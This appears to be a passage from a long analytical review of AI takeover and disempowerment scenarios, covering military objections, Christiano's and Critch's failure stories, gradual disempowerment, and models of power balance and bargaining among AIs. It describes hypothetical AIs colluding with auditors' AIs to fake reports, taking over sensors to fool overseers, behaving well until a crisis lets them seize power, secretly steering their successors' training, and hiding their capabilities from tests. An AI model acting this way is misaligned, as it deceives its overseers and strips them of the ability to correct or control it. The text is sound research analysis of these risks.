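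Hill and Gerras (2024) argue in *Beyond Belief*, an article for the US Army War College, that moral concerns should not limit the development of AI that makes lethal decisions by itself. They think such objections have rarely stopped a weapon, and that rules work better after both sides have the weapon. Their article shows that the idea has support inside the military, but not that the military will adopt it or could do so quickly.

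### Would armies hand over the controls?

Steckler agrees that badly controlled AI could do large-scale harm, especially in military hands, but doubts that it could seize power. He thinks an AI would have to capture existing weapons, build its own, or use persuasion or threats to keep armies from fighting back, each much harder than breaking into a company's computers.

Hackers can't reach most weapons. The United States has more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Its aircraft, tanks and guns are generally under guard, need human operators and have no internet connection. When Steckler commanded a company, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He believes AI agents in total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it.

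This is a very good objection to a takeover by hacking alone, and it applies to almost every army today. It weakens as weapons become autonomous, because autonomous weapons depend on software. If misaligned AIs wrote or updated that software for the manufacturer, keeping the finished weapon off the internet would not make it safe.

Weapons also need people to operate them. Human pilots fly most of today's "AI-enabled" drones, and crews have to switch on the small ones and launch many of the larger ones from catapults. The software is usually narrow AI, built for one job, rather than the kind of general model that could plan a takeover. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with Robert Sparrow, warns that AI increasingly directs weapons with minimal human oversight. A program that picks out targets may kill people by mistake even if it can't coordinate a takeover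 with other AIs or people.

Automation would weaken Steckler's objection about the need for human crews more directly than the other objections, since armies automate partly to need fewer people. A drone that launches, refuels and repairs itself has no crew to refuse an order. The objection would still mostly hold if armies automated flying and aiming but left people in charge of arming and launching.

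Armies may be slow to change. Steckler notes that some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. American nuclear command systems used eight-inch floppy disks, 1970s technology, until 2019. But the cavalry example also counts against him, because although the horses would have kept going if every tank had broken down, they were little use against tanks that worked. Old equipment protects people from an automated force only if it can still defeat that force.

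War can also greatly speed up military procurement. The United States still had horse cavalry in 1940, and by the end of 1945 it had built nearly 300,000 military aircraft. A government that believed its rival was about to field a robot army might accept risks that it would reject in peacetime. The argument from slow procurement is therefore weaker during an arms race.

An AI would not need to capture weapons if leaders ordered their forces to stand down. But, as Steckler points out, subordinates would also have to obey. The AI would need to deceive or frighten enough officers, any of whom might question a strange order. Officers are a weaker safeguard if AI writes their briefings, relays their orders and answers their questions. Even then, two officers who know each other can still confirm an order face to face, however many of their weapons are autonomous.

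The state also has an advantage over any company. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) puts the total chance that an AI company's leader comes to control the world at only about 8 per cent, assuming superintelligence arrives and reliably does what its controllers intend. The chance is low mainly because the government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A misaligned AI inside the company would face the same government. It might be harder to notice than an ambitious executive, but it would lack an executive's legal authority.

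### Supplies and time

Automated armed forces would still need fuel, spare parts and replacement robots. They might be harder to supply than human forces, because advanced weapons need chips and other parts that few factories can make. AIs could keep them supplied only if mines, transport and factories ran largely without people, or if people kept these running without knowing whom they were supplying.

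Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, thinks stories such as *AI 2027* pass over the practical problems of a global attack, such as hauling materials across the world and hiding the preparations. A stronger chess player will beat a weaker one even if nobody can predict the moves, but a chess player doesn't face those problems. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect superintelligence to surpass people in military ability as well as in science and economics. They point out that in the board game Go, AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within a year.

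The example from Go supports their claim that AI abilities can improve very fast. It doesn't do much to answer Kaveh, because a Go program can play millions of practice games in the time it takes to pour a factory's foundations. Better planning would reduce the materials and time a war required, but nobody knows by how much. If war still took a lot of both, even for a superintelligence, a deal with humans would be more attractive to it.

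Steckler's last objection is that all this would take time, during which people would become more alert to the danger. He grants that a superintelligence might overcome any one obstacle, but thinks it unlikely to overcome them all. But the number of obstacles matters less than whether the same ability overcomes several of them. Suppose a takeover required five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. If the steps were independent, the chance of completing all five would be about 3 per cent. However, an AI capable enough to complete the first might well be capable enough to complete the rest. If success at the first step raised the chance at each later step to 90 per cent, the chance of completing all five would be about 33 per cent.

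Delay also protects people less if the AI can wait. In Karnofsky's account, misaligned AIs mostly behave well for years while people build more of them, connect them to the economy and perhaps put them in charge of weapons. The AIs would then have less trouble getting supplies, because people would already have built the factories and robots for their own reasons. People might see warning signs, but Karnofsky compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

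Waiting is also risky for the AI, because developers keep replacing their models. If a company released a new model every six months, a plan that needed ten years of military automation would have to survive about twenty replacements. Even if each new model had a 90 per cent chance of sharing the old one's hidden goal, the chance that all twenty did would be only about 12 per cent. An AI that secretly controlled the training of its successors could greatly improve those odds, so the AI company may be a better place to stop this kind of takeover than the battlefield.

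## How could humans lose control if no AI dominates?

People could lose control of society without any AI seizing it, by handing over one decision after another because each handover benefits whoever makes it. A shipping company might let AI choose its routes, then its prices and finally its investments. Its competitors and the ministries that regulate them would do the same. Eventually people might depend on thousands of AI-run organisations that nobody could switch off without serious harm and that needed nothing from people.

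Humans could lose control even if no AI plots against them or wins a war. In some scenarios, the AIs seek power for themselves. In others, each AI does roughly what its owner asked, and people lose out because the owners are competing.

### Why would people keep handing over decisions?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts with the ordinary business reasons for replacing workers with AI. An employer who wants a hundred more accountants has to find people who have trained for years, but one who uses AI only needs more computing power. AI also works around the clock and has no minimum wage. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, so employers come to need AI even sooner.

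Competition can force companies to let AI act without human checks. Suppose two trading companies use the same AI, which can close 500 profitable deals a day. One lets it act alone. The other employs ten managers who can each check 20 deals a day, so it closes only 200. The checks are worth keeping if they prevent losses greater than the managers' pay plus the profit on the 300 missed deals. As the AI gets faster and makes fewer mistakes, checking its work means missing more deals and prevents fewer losses.

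Growiec and Prettner apply the same reasoning to whole economies. They doubt that people would stay involved in decisions for long if their slowness held back growth, because anyone willing to do without human decisions could gain a great deal.

People can delegate a decision without losing control of it. A restaurant owner who hires a manager is still in charge as long as the owner can dismiss the manager. Kulveit and colleagues ask what gives people this kind of power over large institutions. Part of the answer is that people can vote, strike and choose what to buy. Governments and companies also have to keep people healthy, educated and fairly cooperative because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. People easily overlook how much this need protects them, because no society has ever been without it.

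Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending. A general strike that halved those taxes would cost it 40 per cent of its revenue, so it would have to listen to the strikers. If AI companies later paid most of the taxes and the people's share fell to 10 per cent, the same strike would cost the government only 5 per cent. The strikers would have the same legal rights as before but much less leverage.

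### A whimper, a bang and a false picture

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways of losing control in *What failure looks like* (2019). One arises because some goals are much easier to measure than others. For example, trial and error can show which advertisement makes Bob vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would lead to the kind of society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that quickly. AI would therefore get better at persuading Bob much faster than at helping him decide.

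The same would happen throughout society. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints by hiding their failures. Advisers would mislead investors who tried to improve the world into thinking they had succeeded. People would notice some of this and choose better measures. But as the system became more complicated, they would need AI to design the corrections, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable.

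Meanwhile people would be getting richer, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", because there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

His other version ends "with a bang". Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and an AI that wants influence has good reason to score well, because people give useful systems more responsibility. Testing AIs for trustworthiness might only teach them to seem trustworthy. Influence-seeking AIs would behave well until society depended on them so much that it couldn't recover if many failed at once. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might disrupt a few systems, and the failures would spread. The influence-seeking AIs would then gain more by grabbing what they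 could than by staying on good terms with existing institutions.

Rival AIs wouldn't need a shared plan to take control from humans if a crisis changed all their incentives at once. People could also lose control without a crisis. A general might find one day that an automated army ignores orders, and that the systems meant to correct the fault ignore them too.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce AIs that seek influence. Influence is useful for many goals, which suggests such AIs could be common. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it is clever enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

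Christiano's 2021 *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes a society that handles AI more competently than he expects, but in which alignment is also harder than he expects. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors' AI to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond by adding sensors and punishing collusion. Each fix works for a while, but the AIs keep getting more capable and are still trying to make the world look good to their overseers. Eventually the easiest way to do that is to control what the sensors record and stop people from interfering. The AIs then kill people or take away all their power. Christiano regarded this as a fairly unusual case, around the 10th to 20th percentile for how hard alignment is, how well society copes and how badly things end.

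### An economy that runs without people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by another AI researcher, Andrew Critch, tells stories in which AIs pursue production and please people only as long as that helps them produce. In one story, the Production Web, companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon let it run their departments. Companies that hold out fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another because they can close deals faster. Together they can eventually make everything they need without outside companies.

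People have little reason to object at first. Goods are very cheap, and the workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Regulators can't trace the companies' payments because the companies have stopped using ordinary banks. Courts can't easily find fault with the companies either, because they judge competition cases by whether consumers are worse off. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they rely on the companies for basic necessities, and the factories are well defended. The companies go on producing as much as they can and gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

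The Flash Economy is a much faster version. A company launches a digital currency and releases free software for building automated organisations that negotiate deals and take a share of the profits. Dozens of these organisations exist by day 60, and by day 150 they do business with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information whenever it makes a company more willing to deal with them. One builds free homes, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, and others give cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise demand regulation. Early in the second year, one organisation arranges for every nuclear power to disarm, using armed drones to pressure some of the leaders.

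Three of the organisations then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory builds five more a day until its materials run out. Without that limit, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. In Critch's story this takes months, but people still have very little time to respond.

When one of the three AIs begins to expand faster than the others, they avoid a war by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. Each AI fortifies its own sector in case the others attack later. This is the clearest example in these stories of a balance of power among AIs. The agreement protects each AI from the other two, but people get no sector because they have no force that the AIs need to fear. The AIs are not really a coalition against humanity, since they agree only to leave one another alone and don't fully trust one another to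 do so. People die because the factories use up what people need to survive.

| Scenario | What the AIs pursue | How people lose control | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Goals that are easy to measure | Manipulation gradually outcompetes human judgement | They may survive with little influence |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Influence | Many systems stop obeying during a crisis | They lose control completely and may suffer great destruction |
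| Another (outer) alignment failure story | A world that looks good to overseers | AIs take over the sensors that people rely on | They die or lose all power |
| Production Web | Production | Automated companies come to need only one another | They run out of necessities |
| Flash Economy | Production and trade | The same, within about two years | They run out of necessities |

The Production Web doesn't explain why the companies' AIs, if they did what shareholders wanted, wouldn't warn them before the farmland ran out. Critch answers that the boards loosen control themselves. At first, each AI chief executive meets its board regularly to check that its decisions are acceptable. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop asking, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down together,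 but they fail to agree on it.

This explains how boards could lose track of what their companies were doing, but it doesn't fully explain why an AI that cared about its shareholders would let them starve. An AI that keeps its owners content from day to day while leading them to their deaths is misaligned in the ordinary sense. Better alignment would prevent much of the harm in the Production Web, although companies with well-aligned AIs could still fail to agree on a slower pace.

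### Does it matter which AIs take part?

Critch's main claim is that a process like this can continue whichever companies or AIs carry it out. He compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon catches up. If you wanted to keep one of them away from the restaurant, it might be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to divert that person alone. Critch calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it recovers from interruptions, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who does what.

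He makes the point by retelling the Production Web with different details. In one version, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend. But some countries grow rich by relaxing their rules to attract the companies, so stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. By then, shutting the companies down would mean a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. All three versions end the same way, because whoever produces more with less human involvement keeps outcompeting the rest.

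Critch describes a similar process in war. Suppose two countries deter each other by promising total retaliation, and each uses AI to detect attacks. A false alarm from one system may be enough to start a catastrophic war. Putting people in charge of the final decision wouldn't necessarily help, because they would see the same false alarm and have orders to retaliate. The danger comes partly from the faulty system and partly from the policy of answering threats with threats.

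Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, says it focuses more on roles, such as producer and consumer, than on particular companies. On this view, whether a market has monopolies, unions and independent regulators may better predict where it is heading than any one company's intentions. Aligning or closing a single company would achieve little if another took its place, so reducing the pressure on all of them would help more. Critch adds that some of these processes are useful, and he supports a proposal to make private regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI risks.

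Critch's stories assume that companies nearly always adopt the most efficient method. A reviewer of the post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation. Who the participants are also matters if one of them has power over the rest. For example, if every company bought its chips from the same few factories, the governments that controlled those factories could slow down all the companies. Critch's claim is therefore most convincing where there are many competitors and none of them can hold the others back.

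### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond business. They think people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time, even if AI improves only gradually and no AI seeks power.

People now do much of the economy's work and, through their spending, largely determine what it produces. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending around 70 per cent. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, but AI could do the complex ones too. If it did, people would lose their main source of income, and with it their influence as customers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simple model in which wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not prove that workers were safe.

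People might still live well on investments or government payments. Suppose they control 95 per cent of spending today and AIs control 5 per cent. If people's spending doubled while the AIs' grew a hundredfold, people's share of the total would fall to about 28 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing might then be unaffordable even though entertainment was almost free.

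**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AIs could also create ideas and pass them on, a harmful ideology might keep spreading no matter how few people survived it. AIs could test millions of messages and find the ones people can't resist faster than societies learn to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever but have little influence over the states they live in.

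Their early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. This shows that a pattern can spread from one AI to another through public culture. But the harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent it, so the case also shows people correcting the problem.

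**The state.** Governments need people to pay taxes and enforce decisions. Even dictators rely on police officers and soldiers, but automated forces would end that need, and AI surveillance could help them stop protests before they began. AI could also draft laws so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand them. Ministers might still sign every law while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what the existing ones meant.

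Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and often listen to them less. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still is. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in where a state's money comes from, although Norway has always needed Norwegians to run its police, courts and army.

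### How decline in one area speeds up the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one part of society fails people, relying on another part for protection can weaken their position there too. If AI took their jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Citizens would then need the government's payments to live, while the government would depend less on their taxes, so it would gain leverage over them.

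Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A government that restricted manipulative AI content would gain more power over what people read and hear. Giving voters more direct power would make the state more responsive, but also easier to influence through AI-made propaganda.

AI companies could also use success in one area to gain power in another. A company that replaced its workers with AI could spend some of the extra profit on lobbying and buying news outlets, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes. Its former workers would have less money to support unions, newspapers or political parties that opposed it. The next law allowing more automation would be easier to pass and would further increase the company's profits.

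The same connections can also work in people's favour. Unemployment can lead to protests, protests can change governments, and governments can break up companies. Kulveit and colleagues think the harmful effects would be stronger because companies, states and individuals would each keep finding it useful to rely more on AI, while restricting it would only work if many of them accepted a loss together.

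### Would people resist?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects a series of smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, to weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh describes in detail how one problem makes another worse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both accounts say too little about how people might organise, fight back and change the outcome.

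Such resistance has many precedents. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Striking American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier workers.

People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of powerful AI could produce new laws, mass movements or violence before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", meaning a break in social life that is caused by anticipating a technological breakthrough and is large enough to change how AI develops. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly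 controls China's economy, so a social singularity is more likely to take different paths in different places than to cause a single worldwide decline.

This is a fair criticism of the gradual accounts, but resistance can fail. The Luddites didn't stop the mechanisation of the textile industry, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts often didn't last. A failed revolt can even strengthen the existing order. Some people would also defend AI because their jobs depended on it or they had become attached to an AI companion. Differences between countries might not help either, since Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that restrain AI to fall behind those that don't.

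Whether resistance works may depend on when it happens. Strikes are powerful while employers still need the strikers, and mutinies while the army still needs soldiers. People would have the most leverage early, when many were still getting richer and the danger was hardest to see. Jedlička doesn't claim to predict when resistance would succeed. If the argument is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but people could also lose a violent struggle.

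### Could owners and voters simply refuse?

If AIs reliably obey their owners, the owners can change the AIs' instructions, and voters can elect a government that forces the owners to do so. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 essay, therefore treats all humans losing power as fairly unlikely once alignment is solved. The essay's guess is that this is about ten times less likely than a few people seizing extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. It also suggests that people could deal with the problems as they appeared, whereas a coup may be impossible to reverse by the time anyone notices it.

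The cost of looking after people might also be small. Suppose one AI-run company reinvests 99 per cent of its income, and another reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. If they earn the same return, the second will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time the first has grown 10,000-fold. Competition would take a very long time to eliminate a company that was only slightly more generous.

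However, keeping people in charge may cost far more than supporting them comfortably. In the earlier trading company example, human checks reduced the number of deals by 60 per cent. Competition might therefore allow a generous income for everyone but not human supervision of important decisions.

Owners and voters may also see the danger and still be unable to stop it. The heads of AI companies already warn of catastrophe while racing to build more powerful systems, often arguing that somebody else would build them anyway. Agreement might be easier if only a few governments had to take part. The United States, its allies and China control most of the world's economy and computing power, and they would have a very strong reason to cooperate if their AIs truthfully told them that everyone was about to die. That reason would be much weaker if they expected people to become rich and slowly lose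 influence.

Even perfectly obedient AIs have to obey someone or something. If a government's AIs served the president personally, the president could become a dictator. If they served the state as a whole and followed its existing rules, perhaps no person could redirect them. They might refuse to help citizens plan a radical reform because the plan would break the law.

Some people may willingly hand power to AIs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might make better decisions and give people more effective control over what happens to them. Handing over power could then be reasonable, but it would be risky if people couldn't take it back after discovering that they had misjudged the AIs.

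### How would anyone notice?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, describes gradual loss of control as having no single culprit or defining event. Testing individual AI models before release would therefore miss much of it. People would also have to watch how society used the models and whether everyone could still meet their basic needs.

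Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI, how much money AIs spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP. They also suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policy-making and the security forces. At the start of 2025, they judged that automated systems made only a small share of economic choices, such as those in product recommendations, trading and logistics, and that people still guided most of the economy.

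Counting human signatures would not be enough to tell whether humans were still in control. A bank might require an employee to approve every loan its AI recommends, and the employee might approve 9,999 out of 10,000. That could be because the AI is almost always right, or because the employee has stopped reading the recommendations. The bank could find out by secretly adding bad recommendations and seeing how many the employee rejected. It could also switch the AI off for a week to see whether its staff could still make the decisions themselves.

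## Would a balance of power among AIs protect humans?

If several AIs held power and none could defeat the others, people might be safer than under a single AI. Some of the AIs might take humanity's side, and the rest might hinder each other. But to be protected, people would need either enough allies among the AIs or something the other AIs wanted and could not take.

### A gamble on one AI, or a few allies among many

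Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who modelled how one AI might disable another, think people would be safer in a world with many AIs. They suppose that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning it wants what people want. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, but if many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side.

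Misaligned AIs might also be useful allies. Small countries often gain influence by joining alliances, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people could do the same. But small countries usually bring something to an alliance. Iceland, for example, has no army but was a founding member of NATO, largely because of its position in the North Atlantic. People would need to offer AIs something as valuable.

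Wu compares one AI with many in three situations. In the worst, no AI cares about people. A single AI could exterminate them whenever it liked, but one of several AIs might prevent this if it expected a rival to benefit more than it would from people's deaths. AIs busy fighting each other might also leave people alone long enough for them to recover some strength. In the best situation, every AI wants to help. Rivals are still useful because they can correct each other's mistakes. For example, an AI asked to make people happy might drug them, and only other AIs might be strong enough to stop it. In the middle situation, some AIs are friendly and others are hostile, and people could side with the friendly ones.

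Wu's argument about the worst situation is the weakest of the three. AIs that can block one another can also make a deal that harms people, as the three AIs in Critch's Flash Economy do when they divide up the Earth. The argument about correcting mistakes is stronger, but it applies to situations where people are in the least danger.

Having many AIs also gives people more chances to learn. If no single AI can seize all power, people may be able to recover from an early failure and study what went wrong before they build the next system. They could treat a few misaligned AIs much as they treat criminals, as long as most AIs obeyed the rules and defence was not much harder than attack. If only one AI in ten were aligned, however, the misaligned AIs would far outnumber those available to police them.

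### How many allies would be enough?

Suppose there are ten equally strong AIs, each with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent. This is much better than the 10 per cent chance with a single AI. But if people need at least three aligned AIs to be safe, the probability is only about 7 per cent.

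If misalignment were fully correlated, either all ten AIs would be aligned or all ten would be misaligned. The table also shows a case halfway between full correlation and independence, with a 50 per cent chance that all ten turn out the same way and a 50 per cent chance that each turns out independently.

| Aligned AIs that people need | Independent | Halfway | All ten alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
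| At least 2 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| At least 3 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| At least 6 (a majority) | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Ten AIs are safer than one if people need only one or two of them as allies, though correlated misalignment reduces or removes that advantage. If people need three or more allies, ten AIs are no safer than one, and correlation helps, because humanity's best hope is then that whatever makes one AI aligned makes them all aligned.

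The more AIs there are, the more predictable the share that is aligned. With 100 independent AIs, each with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least 5 per cent are aligned is about 98 per cent, but the chance that at least 30 per cent are is practically zero. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument for large populations therefore works only if a tenth of the AIs can protect people from the other nine-tenths.

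A balance of power among AIs is most useful if misalignment is rare, and much less useful if it is the norm. If each AI had a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, a single AI would leave a 10 per cent chance of disaster. With ten independent AIs, the chance of not getting an aligned majority would be about 0.2 per cent.

The AIs would probably not be equally strong, and one ally with most of the world's computers could protect humans better than five weak ones. It also matters whether the misaligned AIs unite. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Elara-3 faced two AIs that had allied with each other, but it was strong enough to bargain for a share on people's behalf. An equally well-meaning AI with few computers and no weapons might have got them nothing.

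### Caught between warring AIs

People could also die in a conflict that had little to do with them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity might become a "civilian casualty" if AIs fought long wars that none of them could win. For example, an AI that wanted to weaken a rival might attack the power stations that supplied the rival's data centres. The rival might have backup generators, but hospitals and water pumps that relied on the same stations could fail within days.

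Having many AIs gives people a better chance of an ally but adds the risk of a war between AIs. Suppose there are ten AIs, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned. Suppose also that one aligned AI is enough to protect people, and that a war between AIs would kill everyone. People then have about a 65 per cent chance of having an ally, compared with 10 per cent if there is only one AI. They are better off with ten AIs as long as the total risk of war is below about 85 per cent.

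A risk of 2 per cent a year would use up that seemingly comfortable margin in about 93 years, or in about 66 years in the halfway case. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that, if conflict were common enough, it could be safer to gamble once on a single AI, though they still tentatively prefer many. Their preference makes most sense if wars between AIs would be limited or become rarer over time, but nobody has good evidence about either.

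### What could people bargain with?

If few AIs are aligned, people have to depend on the unaligned ones needing them. Mohseni examines how long that need could last. He models the AIs as one party at first, and asks whether a deal with them could leave people better off than they were before AI.

People and the AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People's well-being is

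1 − e<sup>−*sx*</sup>,

where *x* is their share and *s* is how productive the resources are in their hands. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1, so their well-being was 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for people, *s* is 10, and a share of 0.1 gives them the same 0.63.

The AI in this version cares only about its own output. It is fully productive only if it leaves people enough to maintain their work, institutions and infrastructure. Suppose this takes a share of 0.2. If people get less, they can't contribute, and the AI produces only a fraction θ of what it otherwise would from the same resources. The higher θ is, the less the AI depends on people.

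If θ is 0.7, an AI that takes everything and works alone produces 70 per cent of the maximum. If it leaves people a share of 0.25, it produces 75 per cent, and people are much better off than they were before AI. Both sides can gain from a deal as long as

θ < 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

An AI that is 85 per cent as productive alone as it is with people would give up at most 15 per cent of the resources for their help. People could live better on that share than they did before AI, but they couldn't keep up the work the AI expected in return, so the two sides would not reach a deal.

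How much the AI still needs people matters, but its capability makes no difference if θ stays the same. In that case, an AI that becomes ten times as capable produces ten times as much both with and without people's help.

People may also get a bad deal when a good one is possible. Suppose a share of 0.05 is enough to keep them working. An AI that can dictate terms will offer no more than that, unless people would do better by refusing. At that share, their well-being would be about 0.39, or 62 per cent of what it was before AI. When Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions, a deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37 per cent. These last two percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities.

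Once the AI is fully independent, people have nothing to sell, but they may still be able to threaten it. In the example, they need a tenth of the resources to live as well as before. The AI will leave them that much only if it expects to lose more than 10 per cent of its possible output when talks fail. Suppose people could destroy equipment that produces 20 units. An AI that produces 100 units would lose 20 per cent of its output, which is a serious threat, but an AI that produces 1,000 units would lose only 2 per cent.

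### Would competition between AIs help?

Several AIs might compete to work with people. In Mohseni's model, they would offer people a larger share until the winner did no better than it would without them. Competition doesn't make AIs need people more, so it can't raise people's share beyond that point. If each AI is 70 per cent as productive without people as with them, people's share can reach 0.3. If each is 95 per cent as productive, people can get at most 0.05, however many AIs are competing.

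People compete with one another too. If an AI can buy the same work from any of several groups, the groups will undercut one another until none gains anything from a deal. To prevent this, people would have to bargain together or control something the AI could not get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips.

That control might protect only the people who had it. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays better off than it was before AI until the AI can produce more than 92 per cent as much without the elite as with it. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them well before that point. This gap depends partly on Mohseni's assumption that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. When he gave both groups the same position, the gap disappeared at the one level of AI independence he reports.

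Any leverage people have is also useful only if they know when to use it. They might plan to stop AI development before systems become independent. But if people would stop any AI that seemed too capable, even an aligned AI might hide its abilities so that it could continue its work. Mohseni shows that tests could then fail to reveal how capable AIs are when people most need to know.

### Would the aligned AIs keep their strength?

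Aligned AIs could become less common because helping people leaves them with fewer resources. Mohseni assumes that different versions of an AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned version leaves a tenth to people and a misaligned one keeps everything, so without any penalty the misaligned version spreads faster.

Penalties can reverse this. Suppose monitors take away half of a misaligned version's resources whenever they catch it. If they catch it half the time, it loses a quarter of its resources on average, more than the tenth that the aligned version gives away, so the misaligned version dies out. If they catch it less than one time in five, the misaligned version takes over.

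The monitors might be AIs from the same population, in which case fewer would report misaligned AIs as more AIs became misaligned. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs when nearly all AIs are aligned, the tipping point is 60 per cent misaligned, below which misaligned AIs die out and above which they take over. If monitors catch only a quarter in that same situation, the tipping point falls to 20 per cent. If nine in ten AIs were misaligned at the start, this kind of monitoring would fail immediately.

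The result also weakens the hope that one friendly AI could look after humanity indefinitely. Suppose all AIs earn 10 per cent a year on their resources. The misaligned ones reinvest everything, while an aligned AI gives half its income to people and so grows by only 5 per cent a year. If it starts with a tenth of all AI resources, it will have about 1 per cent after fifty years. Other AIs that care a little about people may make this worse by leaving the AI that cares most to do the giving.

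The aligned AI would still be more than eleven times as rich as when it started, so people might be living very well. It could also reinvest more at first and give more later. Its shrinking share matters most if the other AIs can attack it or outbid people for land and energy. Developers may also be able to prevent much of this selection, since they decide which models to copy and which to retire. Mohseni counts those decisions as a form of penalty, but the decisions protect people only while developers can tell which models are misaligned.

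### Would a stronger AI rather trade than steal?

An AI that could take everything might still gain more by holding back. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) makes this argument about a superintelligence that does not care about people. It wants to make paper clips and needs zinc that people own.

An AI that wants people's zinc buys it if governments can punish theft severely enough and find it worthwhile to do so. If the AI is too strong to punish but other AIs are equally strong, people can move their production to another AI's territory. The AI therefore has a reason to take only part of what they produce, so that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

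Suppose the AI can either take 40 tonnes of zinc every year or take 100 tonnes this year, after which people will leave and it will get only 10 tonnes a year. If it takes the 100 tonnes, it gains 60 tonnes now but loses 30 tonnes in each later year. If it values a tonne in any year at more than two-thirds of a tonne the year before, it will take 40 tonnes a year.

The same calculation can apply to an AI with no rivals. People who have lost everything have little reason to mine more zinc, so a patient AI would tax them rather than rob them. Thompson compares such an AI to a dictator who expects to stay in power and wants a productive country to tax. Rivals would still help people by giving them somewhere else to go, but in this model they are not essential.

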